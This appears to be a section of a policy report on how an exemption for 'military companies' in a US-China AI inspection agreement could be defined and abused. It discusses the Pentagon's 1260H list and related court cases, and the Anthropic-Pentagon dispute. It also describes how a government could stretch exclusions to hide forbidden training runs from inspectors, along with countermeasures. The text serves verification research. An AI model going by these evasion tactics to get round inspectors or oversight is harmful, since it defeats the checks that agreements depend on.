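If an AI agreement exempted "military companies" from inspection, the United States and China would have to agree on which companies those are. The Pentagon already publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, as required by Section 1260H of a 2021 US defence law. Congress wanted the list partly to warn Americans against doing business with these companies, and did not have arms control in mind. But the 1260H list is a useful example of what happens when a government defines "military" very broadly.

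### The statute's tests

Congress first asked for a list of Chinese military companies in 1998, when it was mainly interested in companies the PLA owned or controlled. It widened the definition in 2004, 2021 and 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a ruling in one of several lawsuits by listed companies. To qualify today, a company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and must provide commercial services or make or export goods. It must also meet at least one of two tests.

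Under the first test, a company qualifies if it is owned or controlled by any of certain Chinese organisations, acts as their agent, or is "affiliated with" them. The organisations include the PLA, the police and the Ministry of State Security. They also include three government agencies outside the armed forces: the industry ministry, the commission that manages state-owned companies, and the defence-industry regulator. Congress defined "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association", and the association need not involve any military work.

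The second test asks whether the company is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The grounds that the Pentagon has used include:

- knowingly receiving state assistance through science, technology or industrial programmes connected with military-industrial planning;
- affiliation with the PLA, the industry ministry or certain other state bodies;
- location in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, or affiliation with one;
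- a licence for military production.

Suppose a Chinese company that makes warehouse robots rents an office in a fusion zone for the low rent and accepts an award for promising small manufacturers that comes with a tax break. If it also has a sales office in California, it could meet two of these grounds without ever having sold anything to the PLA.

### The June 2026 list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its 1260H list from 134 entities to 188. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts only 17 parent companies among the additions, including Alibaba and Baidu. The other 48 are subsidiaries of companies already on the list.

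Since 2024 the law has required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company it lists. Most of the justifications in its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) are a sentence or two long, and they don't describe the evidence.

| Company | Main business | Published grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime | Internet services and AI | Affiliation with the industry ministry and, indirectly, the state-owned assets commission |
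| Tencent | Messaging, games and AI | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment and AI chips | Affiliation with the industry ministry and, indirectly, the assets commission |
| BYD | Electric cars | Affiliation with both agencies; a fusion zone |
| JA Solar | Solar panels | "Little Giant" and "Single Champion" awards |
| Chengdu JOUAV | Drones | Affiliation with the PLA and the industry ministry; a "Little Giant" award; a fusion zone |
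| Geosun | Navigation technology | Indirect affiliation with the PLA and two agencies; a military production licence |

The only grounds the Pentagon has published for listing JA Solar, a solar panel maker, are two state awards. "Little Giant" is for specialised smaller companies, and "Single Champion" is for manufacturers that lead the market in one product. JA Solar therefore has the same legal label as JOUAV, which has sold drones to the PLA. Geosun is the only company for which the Pentagon cited a military production licence, the ground most closely connected with weapons.

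DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and iFlytek are not on the Pentagon's public list. Their absence is weak evidence that the Pentagon considers them civilian, because the law covers only companies that operate in the United States and the Pentagon also sends Congress a classified version. The public list is therefore a poor guide to which AI developers work with the PLA. It omits Zhipu, whose offices PLA cyber personnel have allegedly visited, but includes three carmakers and battery makers because of their ties to civilian agencies.

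The Pentagon also has some freedom over when to act. It posted a version of the update in February 2026, withdrew it about an hour later, and posted another in June. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the only notable change in the June version was that it kept two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, on the list.

### What a listing costs

Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies. From 2027, its contractors may not supply it with certain products that include listed companies' goods or services (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Listed companies also cannot get various contracts, grants and loans from the homeland security and energy departments. A listing does not by itself stop Americans from buying a company's products or shares.

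A separate rule bars the Pentagon from contracting with anyone whose lobbyist also represents a listed company. Forced to choose between Chinese companies and American defence contractors, lobbyists have dropped the Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026).

The damage to a company's reputation can be worse. WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for other companies, earned about 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue from American customers. Within weeks of its listing in June, several of those customers had cancelled or paused their projects, although no law yet required them to.

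The 1998 law let the president use emergency economic powers against the companies it covered, and the Treasury based investment restrictions on it. Section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish names, so harsher sanctions would need a separate decision. Still, Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that legal experts think a listing makes later limits on American investment more likely.

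### What evidence the courts have accepted

In March 2021, a federal judge in Washington blocked one of these listings for the first time, under the older law. The Pentagon had listed the smartphone maker Xiaomi largely because it was investing in 5G and AI and its founder had received a state award for entrepreneurs. The judge found this evidence too weak and read "affiliated with" narrowly, to mean effective control or common ownership. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list two months later, but Congress has since defined the term much more loosely, so the same argument would be harder to win today.

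The drone maker DJI had less success with a similar complaint. The Pentagon's public evidence of state assistance was that a Chinese planning agency had named DJI a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status held by 1,636 organisations. A news article described the benefits, which included tax breaks and local subsidies of up to 15 million yuan, about $2.2 million. DJI argued that the article did not show it was receiving any of them.

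In August 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the article was enough. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was receiving the benefits. DJI also alleged that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status and made products with military applications. The court replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

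But the judges did not fully uphold DJI's listing. The Pentagon had also found that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, and had blacked out its entire explanation. The judges sent that question back to the lower court, which can read the secret version. DJI and the Pentagon agreed that the law requires a separate contribution, so the judges assumed it does without deciding the point. If a later court rules that it doesn't, a status that more than 1,600 organisations share could be enough on its own to justify a listing.

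Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence against it and consider its reply before listing it, which the Pentagon had not done. The appeals judges did not review a lower court's finding that the evidence against Hesai was sufficient. They ruled for the company but left it on the list while the Pentagon corrected its mistake.

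According to *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), Hesai's lawyer, James Tysse, warned that the government's reading of the law would cover essentially any technology company operating in China, even an American one. Tysse had a professional incentive to make the law sound alarming, but DJI's examples of Volkswagen and Nissan suggest that he was not exaggerating much.

WuXi AppTec's case went worst for the Pentagon. Officials had claimed that a state-owned aircraft maker's fund held 5.32 per cent of the company, when in fact WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the company.

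Officials had also cited drug studies at Chinese university hospitals and a PLA hospital as evidence of WuXi's affiliation, although their source listed the company only as an outside laboratory. The same source named the University of Michigan as the applicant, a more direct role, for another study at a hospital affiliated with one of those universities. Chief Judge James Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's reasoning would make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company too.

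Boasberg blocked WuXi's listing on 7 August, and the Pentagon removed the company in November, leaving 187 entities on the list. *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026, Global Times) reports that the removal was "without prejudice" to listing the company again. Boasberg's order was preliminary, and the Pentagon can try again to list WuXi if it describes the evidence accurately.

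The Pentagon lost these 2026 cases because it misread documents, hid its reasoning or failed to warn a company, and it can correct all three. No judge held that a close association with a civilian ministry was too weak a reason to call a company military. But Boasberg doubted that the law covers "indirect" affiliation, though he left the question open. The answer could matter a great deal to Tencent, because indirect affiliation with the PLA is the only ground the Pentagon has published for listing it.

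Alibaba sued in California in June 2026, so these Washington rulings may influence Judge Eumi Lee but do not bind her. The company argues that its listing has no basis in fact or law and that the Pentagon never gave it a fair process, according to KIRO 7 (2026). In July Lee temporarily barred the Pentagon from applying the lobbying restriction to Alibaba, but she did not decide whether the company belongs on the list.

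### How the companies and Beijing respond

Alibaba denies any military role. It told the court that no member of its board has a military affiliation and that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing, "not weapons, defense, or intelligence", according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). DJI says it has never made a combat drone and has strict policies against using its drones in combat. WuXi told the Pentagon that it had never taken money from the PLA or the Communist Party.

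Beijing objects in more general terms. Shi (2026) reported in *How will the Pentagon's expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi's US visit?* that foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and drawing up "discriminatory lists". His statement criticises the American definition without making any promise about what a particular company does. It also lets Beijing avoid defending every company on the list, which includes CETC and other state-owned conglomerates that openly make military equipment.

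China's finance ministry retaliated by barring government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026). The ban is fairly mild because it exempts American-owned businesses established in China.

### Could China exclude a company it calls civilian?

If an AI agreement exempted "military companies" and China used the exemption to keep inspectors out of an Alibaba data centre, Beijing would be conceding that Alibaba is a military company, which Alibaba is disputing in California. A formal Chinese declaration would also be much better evidence than the news article that satisfied the judges in DJI's case.

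Confidentiality would do little to protect Alibaba, because the American government, as a party to the agreement, would receive the declaration. Since 2024 the law has also allowed the Pentagon to show a judge classified evidence without showing it to the company.

Such a claim would hurt some companies more than others. Alibaba is already on the list, so its main risk would be further measures. Its shares trade in New York. Pharma Manufacturing's *Is WuXi AppTec a 'Chinese military company' as the Pentagon alleges?* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants American stock exchanges to remove companies on the list immediately. A developer that is not yet on the list but has many American customers could lose even more, as WuXi's experience suggests. Huawei has less to lose because it has faced severe American sanctions for years, and CETC has almost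 nothing to lose.

Beijing would therefore have a reason to be careful about claiming exclusions for its most international companies, which would probably lobby against being excluded. But it could avoid much of the damage by giving secret work to CETC or Huawei. That would help inspectors if the large commercial developers stayed open to inspection. Huawei also has a big computing business, though, and excluding all of it could hide a great deal.

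Washington would face the opposite problem. If American diplomats insisted that inspectors enter the Alibaba data centre, Chinese diplomats could ask why an exemption for military companies did not cover a firm that Washington calls a "Chinese military company". A Pentagon press release quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) has made that question harder to answer by describing fusion as a way for the PLA to acquire technology from organisations that "appear to be civilian entities".

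American diplomats would have a good legal reply, which is that Congress wrote the 1260H definition for American purposes and the agreement's own wording would determine who was exempt. They could add that Alibaba's ties to an industry ministry do not give it military secrets for inspectors to discover. But then they would be conceding that a "Chinese military company" need not do any military work, and Alibaba's lawyers could quote them in court. Chinese diplomats would have a similar problem, because relying on the American list would lend it some credibility.

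The constraint on Beijing looks stronger than the one on Washington, at least for companies that depend on American customers or investors. Washington would mostly risk embarrassment, which governments often tolerate when they care about the outcome. Neither constraint is strong enough to replace a clear definition in the agreement.

Both governments could also avoid most of the contradiction by excluding sites or activities instead of companies. The Pentagon already does this under the American nuclear agreement, which lets it exclude a private contractor's building without claiming that the contractor is part of the armed forces. China could similarly say that Alibaba is a commercial company with navy work in one room of one data centre.

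That position would be consistent for Beijing but awkward for Alibaba. Even one navy project would undermine the company's claim that it does not build products for defence, and the Pentagon might cite it as evidence of a close association with the PLA. The agreement could bar each government from basing sanctions on the other's declarations. But Congress might reject that limit, and Chinese companies might not trust Washington to respect it.

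## Whether nearly any Chinese developer would qualify

If an AI agreement exempted organisations connected with defence, Beijing might be able to claim the exemption for every AI developer in China or for almost none, depending on what counted as a connection. Negotiators could choose among at least six tests, from widest to narrowest:

1. *Legal duty*: the organisation must help the state with security or intelligence work if asked.
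2. *State backing*: the state owns part of the organisation, has funded it or has given it an official designation.
3. *Military contract*: the organisation has sold something to the armed forces.
4. *Defence share*: at least a set share of its revenue or computing goes to defence. The table below assumes a quarter.
5. *Secret site*: secret military work takes place at the address that inspectors want to visit.
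6. *Secret activity*: the particular job that inspectors want to examine is secret military work.

Meeting any of the first four tests would exempt the whole organisation. Meeting the secret-site test would exempt only that site, and meeting the secret-activity test would exempt only that activity.

The table applies these tests to five kinds of organisation. The last two columns matter most, because large companies and start-ups train China's frontier models.

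| Test | State defence institute | Seven Sons laboratory | Civilian university with a few PLA contracts | Large cloud and model company | Start-up with no documented military sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State backing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very likely | Likely |
| Military contract | Yes | Very likely | Yes | Unclear | None known |
| Defence share | Yes | Depends on what counts as the organisation | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | No |
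| Secret site | Yes | Likely | Possibly, in some buildings | Possibly, at one site | None known |
| Secret activity | Its secret projects | Its secret projects | Its secret projects, if any | Its secret projects, if any | None known |

State defence institutes would easily qualify. CETC's 54th Research Institute, for example, won seven of the AI contracts that McFaul and colleagues studied, including one for a system that simulates drone control. Institutes like this won AI contracts worth $132.9 million in two years, more than all 243 nontraditional vendors combined. Inspectors would lose little by staying out of them, as long as Beijing did not start training its largest models there.

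### The doubtful cases

A start-up probably meets the state-backing test because so much Chinese investment now comes from the state. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-linked investors accounted for over 90 per cent of the money pledged to Chinese private equity in 2025, by one data provider's count, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. These figures are shares of money, so they do not show that the state has invested in nine out of ten start-ups. But a developer that needs billions of dollars for chips would struggle to raise it all from other investors.

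Whether a developer would qualify can change quickly, as DeepSeek's funding shows. The company raised almost $16 billion in its second funding round, in October 2026, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. State investors supplied about 27 per cent of that money, up from 2 per cent in the first round, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays the same reporting. They supplied about 19 per cent of the two rounds combined. Registration records list two state-owned telecoms operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the new investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

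DeepSeek has met the test since its first funding round if any state money is enough, but it probably still doesn't if the test requires state control. In that round, every investor except the national AI fund had to give up its voting rights and put its money into an entity held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

The state can also fund developers without buying shares. In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China list subsidised computing among the state support that helps leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses. A test that counted subsidies would therefore cover companies in which the state owned no stake. Counting official designations would widen the test further, because Beijing decides who receives them and could designate a developer the day before an inspection.

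It is unclear whether the large company has any military contracts. The published procurement studies do not name one, but most of the organisations that won a single contract remain unnamed. Such a contract might have nothing to do with fighting. In July 2026, the PLA sought a system based on DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records and clinical decisions, according to IANS. If Alibaba sold the PLA that system, the military-contract test would exempt all of Alibaba's data centres, just as if it had sold a missile guidance system.

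The defence-share test is harder to meet, but it requires negotiators to decide what counts as one organisation. Harbin Engineering University, one of the Seven Sons, lists 59 research institutes on its website. An institute that works on underwater drones might spend most of its time on defence, while the university as a whole spends less than a quarter. The result also depends on whether the test measures revenue or computing, since a navy project could bring in 1 per cent of a company's revenue and use 30 per cent of its chips. Inspectors would need the company's accounts to check either figure, and the value of some defence contracts may be secret.

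Secret work at civilian universities is plausible, but outsiders can rarely confirm it. McFaul and colleagues report that Tsinghua has signed cooperation agreements with two state-owned companies that make missiles and rockets. Their data include 29 universities that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rated as high or very high risk, and 21 of those were civilian. A cooperation agreement does not show that anyone is doing secret work in a particular building, and most of the campus would probably not meet the secret-site test anyway.

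### A company with 100,000 chips

A hypothetical company has 100,000 AI chips, divided equally among five sites. At one site, it uses 2,000 chips for secret work for the navy.

The exclusion's wording could change the amount of excluded compute by a factor of fifty. Excluded chips could be used for hidden training, so the last column gives the time they would need to perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the training compute that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. These times assume the chips are H100s running at about 40 per cent of their rated speed.

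| What the exclusion covers | Excluded chips | Share of the company's chips | Time to train a model like DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation | 100,000 | 100% | About 28 hours |
| The site | 20,000 | 20% | About 6 days |
| The activity | 2,000 | 2% | About 2 months |

Even the narrowest exclusion allows a serious violation if the agreement is strict. The 2,000 chips could exceed Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. If the agreement restricted only runs a hundred times larger, the same chips would need about four years to exceed the limit, so the exclusion would be much less worrying.

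The company would get no exemption under the defence-share test, because only 2 per cent of its computing goes to defence, far short of the required quarter. Inspectors could therefore enter the room where the navy's chips are, which Beijing would hardly accept. A defence-share test would need a second exclusion to protect small secret projects at mainly civilian companies.

Small exclusions can also add up. If fifty companies each had 2,000 excluded chips, China would have 100,000 in total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that advances in distributed training could let many modest data centres train one model together. It argues that a government determined to cheat could easily afford to split a run needing 100,000 H100s among twenty data centres, even if the split raised the cost by 30 per cent. An agreement would therefore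 need to limit each country's total excluded compute as well as each company's.

### How to stretch a narrow exclusion

The company could enlarge a site exclusion by spreading the navy's work around. If it moved 400 of the navy's chips to each of its five sites, all five would contain secret military work, and the exclusion would grow from 20,000 chips to 100,000, though the navy would get no more computing than before. Putting just one navy server in each building would enlarge the exclusion by the same amount.

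An activity exclusion would still cover only 2,000 chips, however the company arranged them. If negotiators wanted to exclude sites, they could require that most of the chips at an excluded site do military work. None of the five sites would then qualify, and the company would have to move the navy's chips into a small building of their own to protect them. Scher and Thiergart recommend a similar separation, advising governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where inspections might expose unrelated secrets.

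Officials could also classify work after an inspection request arrives. Suppose inspectors ask on Monday to see a hall of chips that have been training a chatbot. On Tuesday, officials assign a small naval project to the hall and classify the project. It is real and secret by the time the inspectors arrive, so refusing them entry satisfies the wording of the exclusion.

The obvious remedy is to recognise only exclusions that a state declared before inspectors requested access, but a list of secret military computing sites would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Cryptographic escrow, a technique that Scher and Thiergart describe, could reduce this problem. China would give the inspectorate an encrypted list of its excluded chips, and decrypt only the relevant entry if inspectors asked to see a particular hall. The inspectorate could confirm that China had not changed the entry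 since submitting the list.

This would show when China claimed the exclusion, but not whether the military work was real. China could also put every data centre in the country on the encrypted list, so the agreement would have to set a public limit on the number of chips listed and let inspectors check that the list stayed within it. The list would need regular updates to cover new secret projects, but an update should not apply to any request already under way.

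An exclusion for an activity is the hardest of the three to enlarge by moving chips or backdating a secret. A company could enlarge it much more easily by using one general model for both its civilian and military customers.

### When one model has civilian and military users

Suppose the company trains a general model on 60,000 of its chips. It then offers the model to the public as a chatbot and installs a copy on the navy's 2,000 chips. The navy adapts its copy with secret sonar reports and asks it questions about submarines.

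If the military activity is defined as running and adapting the navy's copy, the exclusion covers 2,000 chips. If it is defined as "developing AI for the navy", the company could say that this includes the original training and claim another 60,000. It might even argue that the navy's use makes the model's weights secret and try to exclude every chip that runs the chatbot, though that would be hard to take seriously while millions of people were using the chatbot. The claim about training is more plausible. The company may have planned from the start to sell the model to the navy, and inspectors can't easily disprove a claim about its intentions.

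Military use alone is too loose a test. With open-weight models, it could exempt a training run because of a user the developer had no contact with. It could even exempt OpenAI's and Anthropic's training runs, given the Chinese military research that AsiaOne described.

A better rule would treat training a general model as civilian, whoever uses the model later. The exclusion would cover only adapting the model with secret data and running it for the armed forces. The PLA seems to want to use commercial models in roughly this way, since it has asked to run several on its own internal networks. The sensitive work would take place there, after the developer had finished training.

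This division would be harder to maintain if Chinese developers kept their best models private and worked more closely with the PLA. According to the two House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Developers might also include secret military data in the original training run. In that case, the agreement could let them hide the data but still require them to declare the size of the run and submit the finished model for safety tests. The navy might object, sometimes reasonably, that the tests would reveal what the model had learned.

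Inspectors would also struggle to tell civilian from military use by measuring chip activity. Scher and Thiergart think that measures such as power use and traffic between chips look much the same whether a model is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. An inspector could not use them to tell the navy's questions from those of ordinary customers.

But this also means that inspectors could take some measurements without learning much about what the navy was asking. If an agreement restricts only large training runs, inspectors need to know only that the navy's 2,000 chips are not training a large model.

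Scher and Thiergart suggest one way to check this. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's questions and answers contain very little. A data centre could therefore divide its chips into groups, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. As an illustration, they propose groups of 128 H100s with links of one megabit per second between groups, intended to make large training runs about 100 times slower. The navy's chips would form about sixteen groups. Inspectors could check the connections with cameras and special network switches, without seeing the model or the navy's questions.

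This arrangement would not suit a navy that wanted to train its own model on all 2,000 chips at once. It would also need protection against hidden connections, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group of chips in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Better methods of distributed training could eventually make the proposed limits too loose. Still, inspectors could learn something useful about chips they could not otherwise examine. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows a similar compromise, in which sensitive sites might have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors.

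### Why Beijing might not claim every developer

Even if the wording let Beijing exempt every developer, doing so could harm those companies. Formally declaring that a company does military work would help Washington justify sanctions against it and could also reduce its supply of chips. The House Select Committee on China says that the American export rule for Nvidia's H200 chip requires certification that the chips will not serve military purposes. An exporter could hardly certify this for a company that China had declared part of its defence sector. The risk to chip supply matters less if Washington blocks the sales anyway, and it tightened its restrictions again in November.

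Chinese developers could also lose foreign users. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb and DoorDash say they have not paid a Chinese developer, so losing them would cost little immediate revenue. But the House committees note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which suggests that the developers hope to earn more from such companies later. The committees' chairmen already want Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, and a Chinese declaration that the developers were military would strengthen their case.

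Chinese universities could lose research partners if China claimed a military exemption for them. After a House report in September 2024 criticised the defence ties of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua. Both American universities acted on a congressional committee's account of the ties, and they would find it even harder to continue such partnerships if China itself had claimed the exemption.

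A claim covering nearly every developer would also be impossible to hide. American officials could argue for months about whether Beijing had a good reason to close one building to inspectors, but if it closed every large commercial data centre in China, they would know at once that the agreement gave them almost nothing to inspect. They could then stop cooperating, even if they couldn't prove a violation. Beijing would therefore do better to use the exclusion sparingly if it wanted the agreement to last. A government that wanted to hide one forbidden training run would also have good reason to close only the building it needed.

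China would presumably want to inspect American developers, too. If Beijing insisted that one military contract was enough to exempt a company, it could not easily object when Washington applied the same test. That gives Beijing a good reason for restraint only if it values what its inspectors would learn. A Chinese government that had joined mainly to appear cooperative, or that expected to learn enough by spying, might accept losing those inspections.

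These consequences make it unlikely that Beijing would openly exempt every developer in an agreement it wanted to keep. They are less likely to stop it from exempting a few companies with little foreign business. They would also have much less effect if China could leave a facility off its declaration, as the United States can under its nuclear exclusion, because a company's foreign customers might never learn of the exemption.

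### Which tests would exempt nearly any developer

Nearly any Chinese developer would qualify under the legal-duty test, because China's National Intelligence Law applies to every organisation in the country. The same is probably true under the state-backing test if any investment, subsidy or award counts, but probably false if the state must control the company.

Public evidence does not show that nearly any Chinese developer would qualify under the military-contract test. Most of the leading developers have no published contract with the PLA, although some may have secret contracts or contracts through unnamed subsidiaries. But Beijing could arrange a small military sale for any developer it wanted to exempt. An agreement could prevent this by counting only contracts signed before a fixed date, though genuine new suppliers would then not qualify.

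The claim that nearly any Chinese developer would qualify is almost certainly false under the defence-share test, if the threshold is a quarter of revenue or computing. It also appears false under the secret-site and secret-activity tests, since there is no public evidence of secret military work at most of the leading developers. The secret-site test could exempt all of them, however, if a single military server were enough for a site to qualify. It would be much harder to exempt them all under the secret-activity test, as long as the agreement treated training general models as civilian.

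All of this assumes that someone outside the Chinese government can question a claim to the exclusion. If the exclusion is self-judging, Beijing can declare any job secret military work and could exempt any developer it chose, however narrow the test.

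## How closely American AI developers are tied to the Pentagon

An exclusion for companies with military contracts would exempt nearly every leading American AI developer. The Pentagon announced contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI on 14 July 2025. Public evidence does not show that the same exclusion would exempt nearly every leading Chinese developer.

### What the companies have signed

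Each of the four contracts was worth up to $200 million, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The Pentagon may have paid much less, but even $20 million would be more than a hundred times the average AI contract that McFaul and colleagues found for Chinese companies outside the state-owned sector.

The contract texts stayed secret until a news site sued and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, all four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on how their models performed, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through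 a simulated crisis.

In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on military missions and threats, partly to inform how they developed their technology. The Pentagon hoped this would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. An American official who wanted to keep inspectors away from a training run could cite that phrase to argue that the run was defence work.

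OpenAI's ties went further in February 2026, when an amended contract provided for its engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that run operations. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that another document included a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording.

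On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks, including those for secret data and those for the most highly classified systems. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the press release from the War Department (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department), lists eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some news reports count only seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts at the time.

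The Pentagon has disclosed little about the terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had not given Congress the details, and asked why it had chosen Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model.

### How Anthropic refused

Anthropic was not on the May list, although its Claude models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what went wrong, relying mostly on undisputed facts.

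In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

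On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk". Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president make companies put defence orders first. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

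Anthropic still refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred the military's contractors and suppliers from doing any business with the company. The following week Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from military systems.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said the company had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to go beyond its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Joel Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects more generally to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Any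 army would share that concern, but Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

### What two courts decided

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She struck down the designation under one law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written in an email to Anthropic about a new contract, "we are very close here". Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so Anthropic had no right to keep its contract.

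On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, because what counts is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop deliberate and deceptive sabotage.

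CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into grounds for blacklisting a supplier. CCIA is a technology industry association that backed Anthropic in court, but Henderson made much the same point.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to the rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

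Anthropic remains excluded from military contracts for now, but the wider bans are no longer in force. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it far from clear that the military had stopped relying on the company's technology (*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, after the designation.

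### What it costs to refuse

An American company can refuse a military demand, explain its refusal publicly and sue the government if it retaliates, but doing so may be very expensive. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue and at least half of what it earned from defence contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures, and one partner stopped using Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work was unrelated to defence. The revenue figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and Lin had limited the damage by suspending most of the measures in March.

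American AI developers used to face fewer consequences for refusing Pentagon work. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find targets, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, and Google carried on with its other business. By July 2025 Google had again signed a military AI contract.

Companies may still be able to negotiate some limits. OpenAI says its agreement rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds close to what Anthropic wanted. Outsiders can't check how firm these limits are, because the government redacted the whole section on oversight from the version of the agreement it released.

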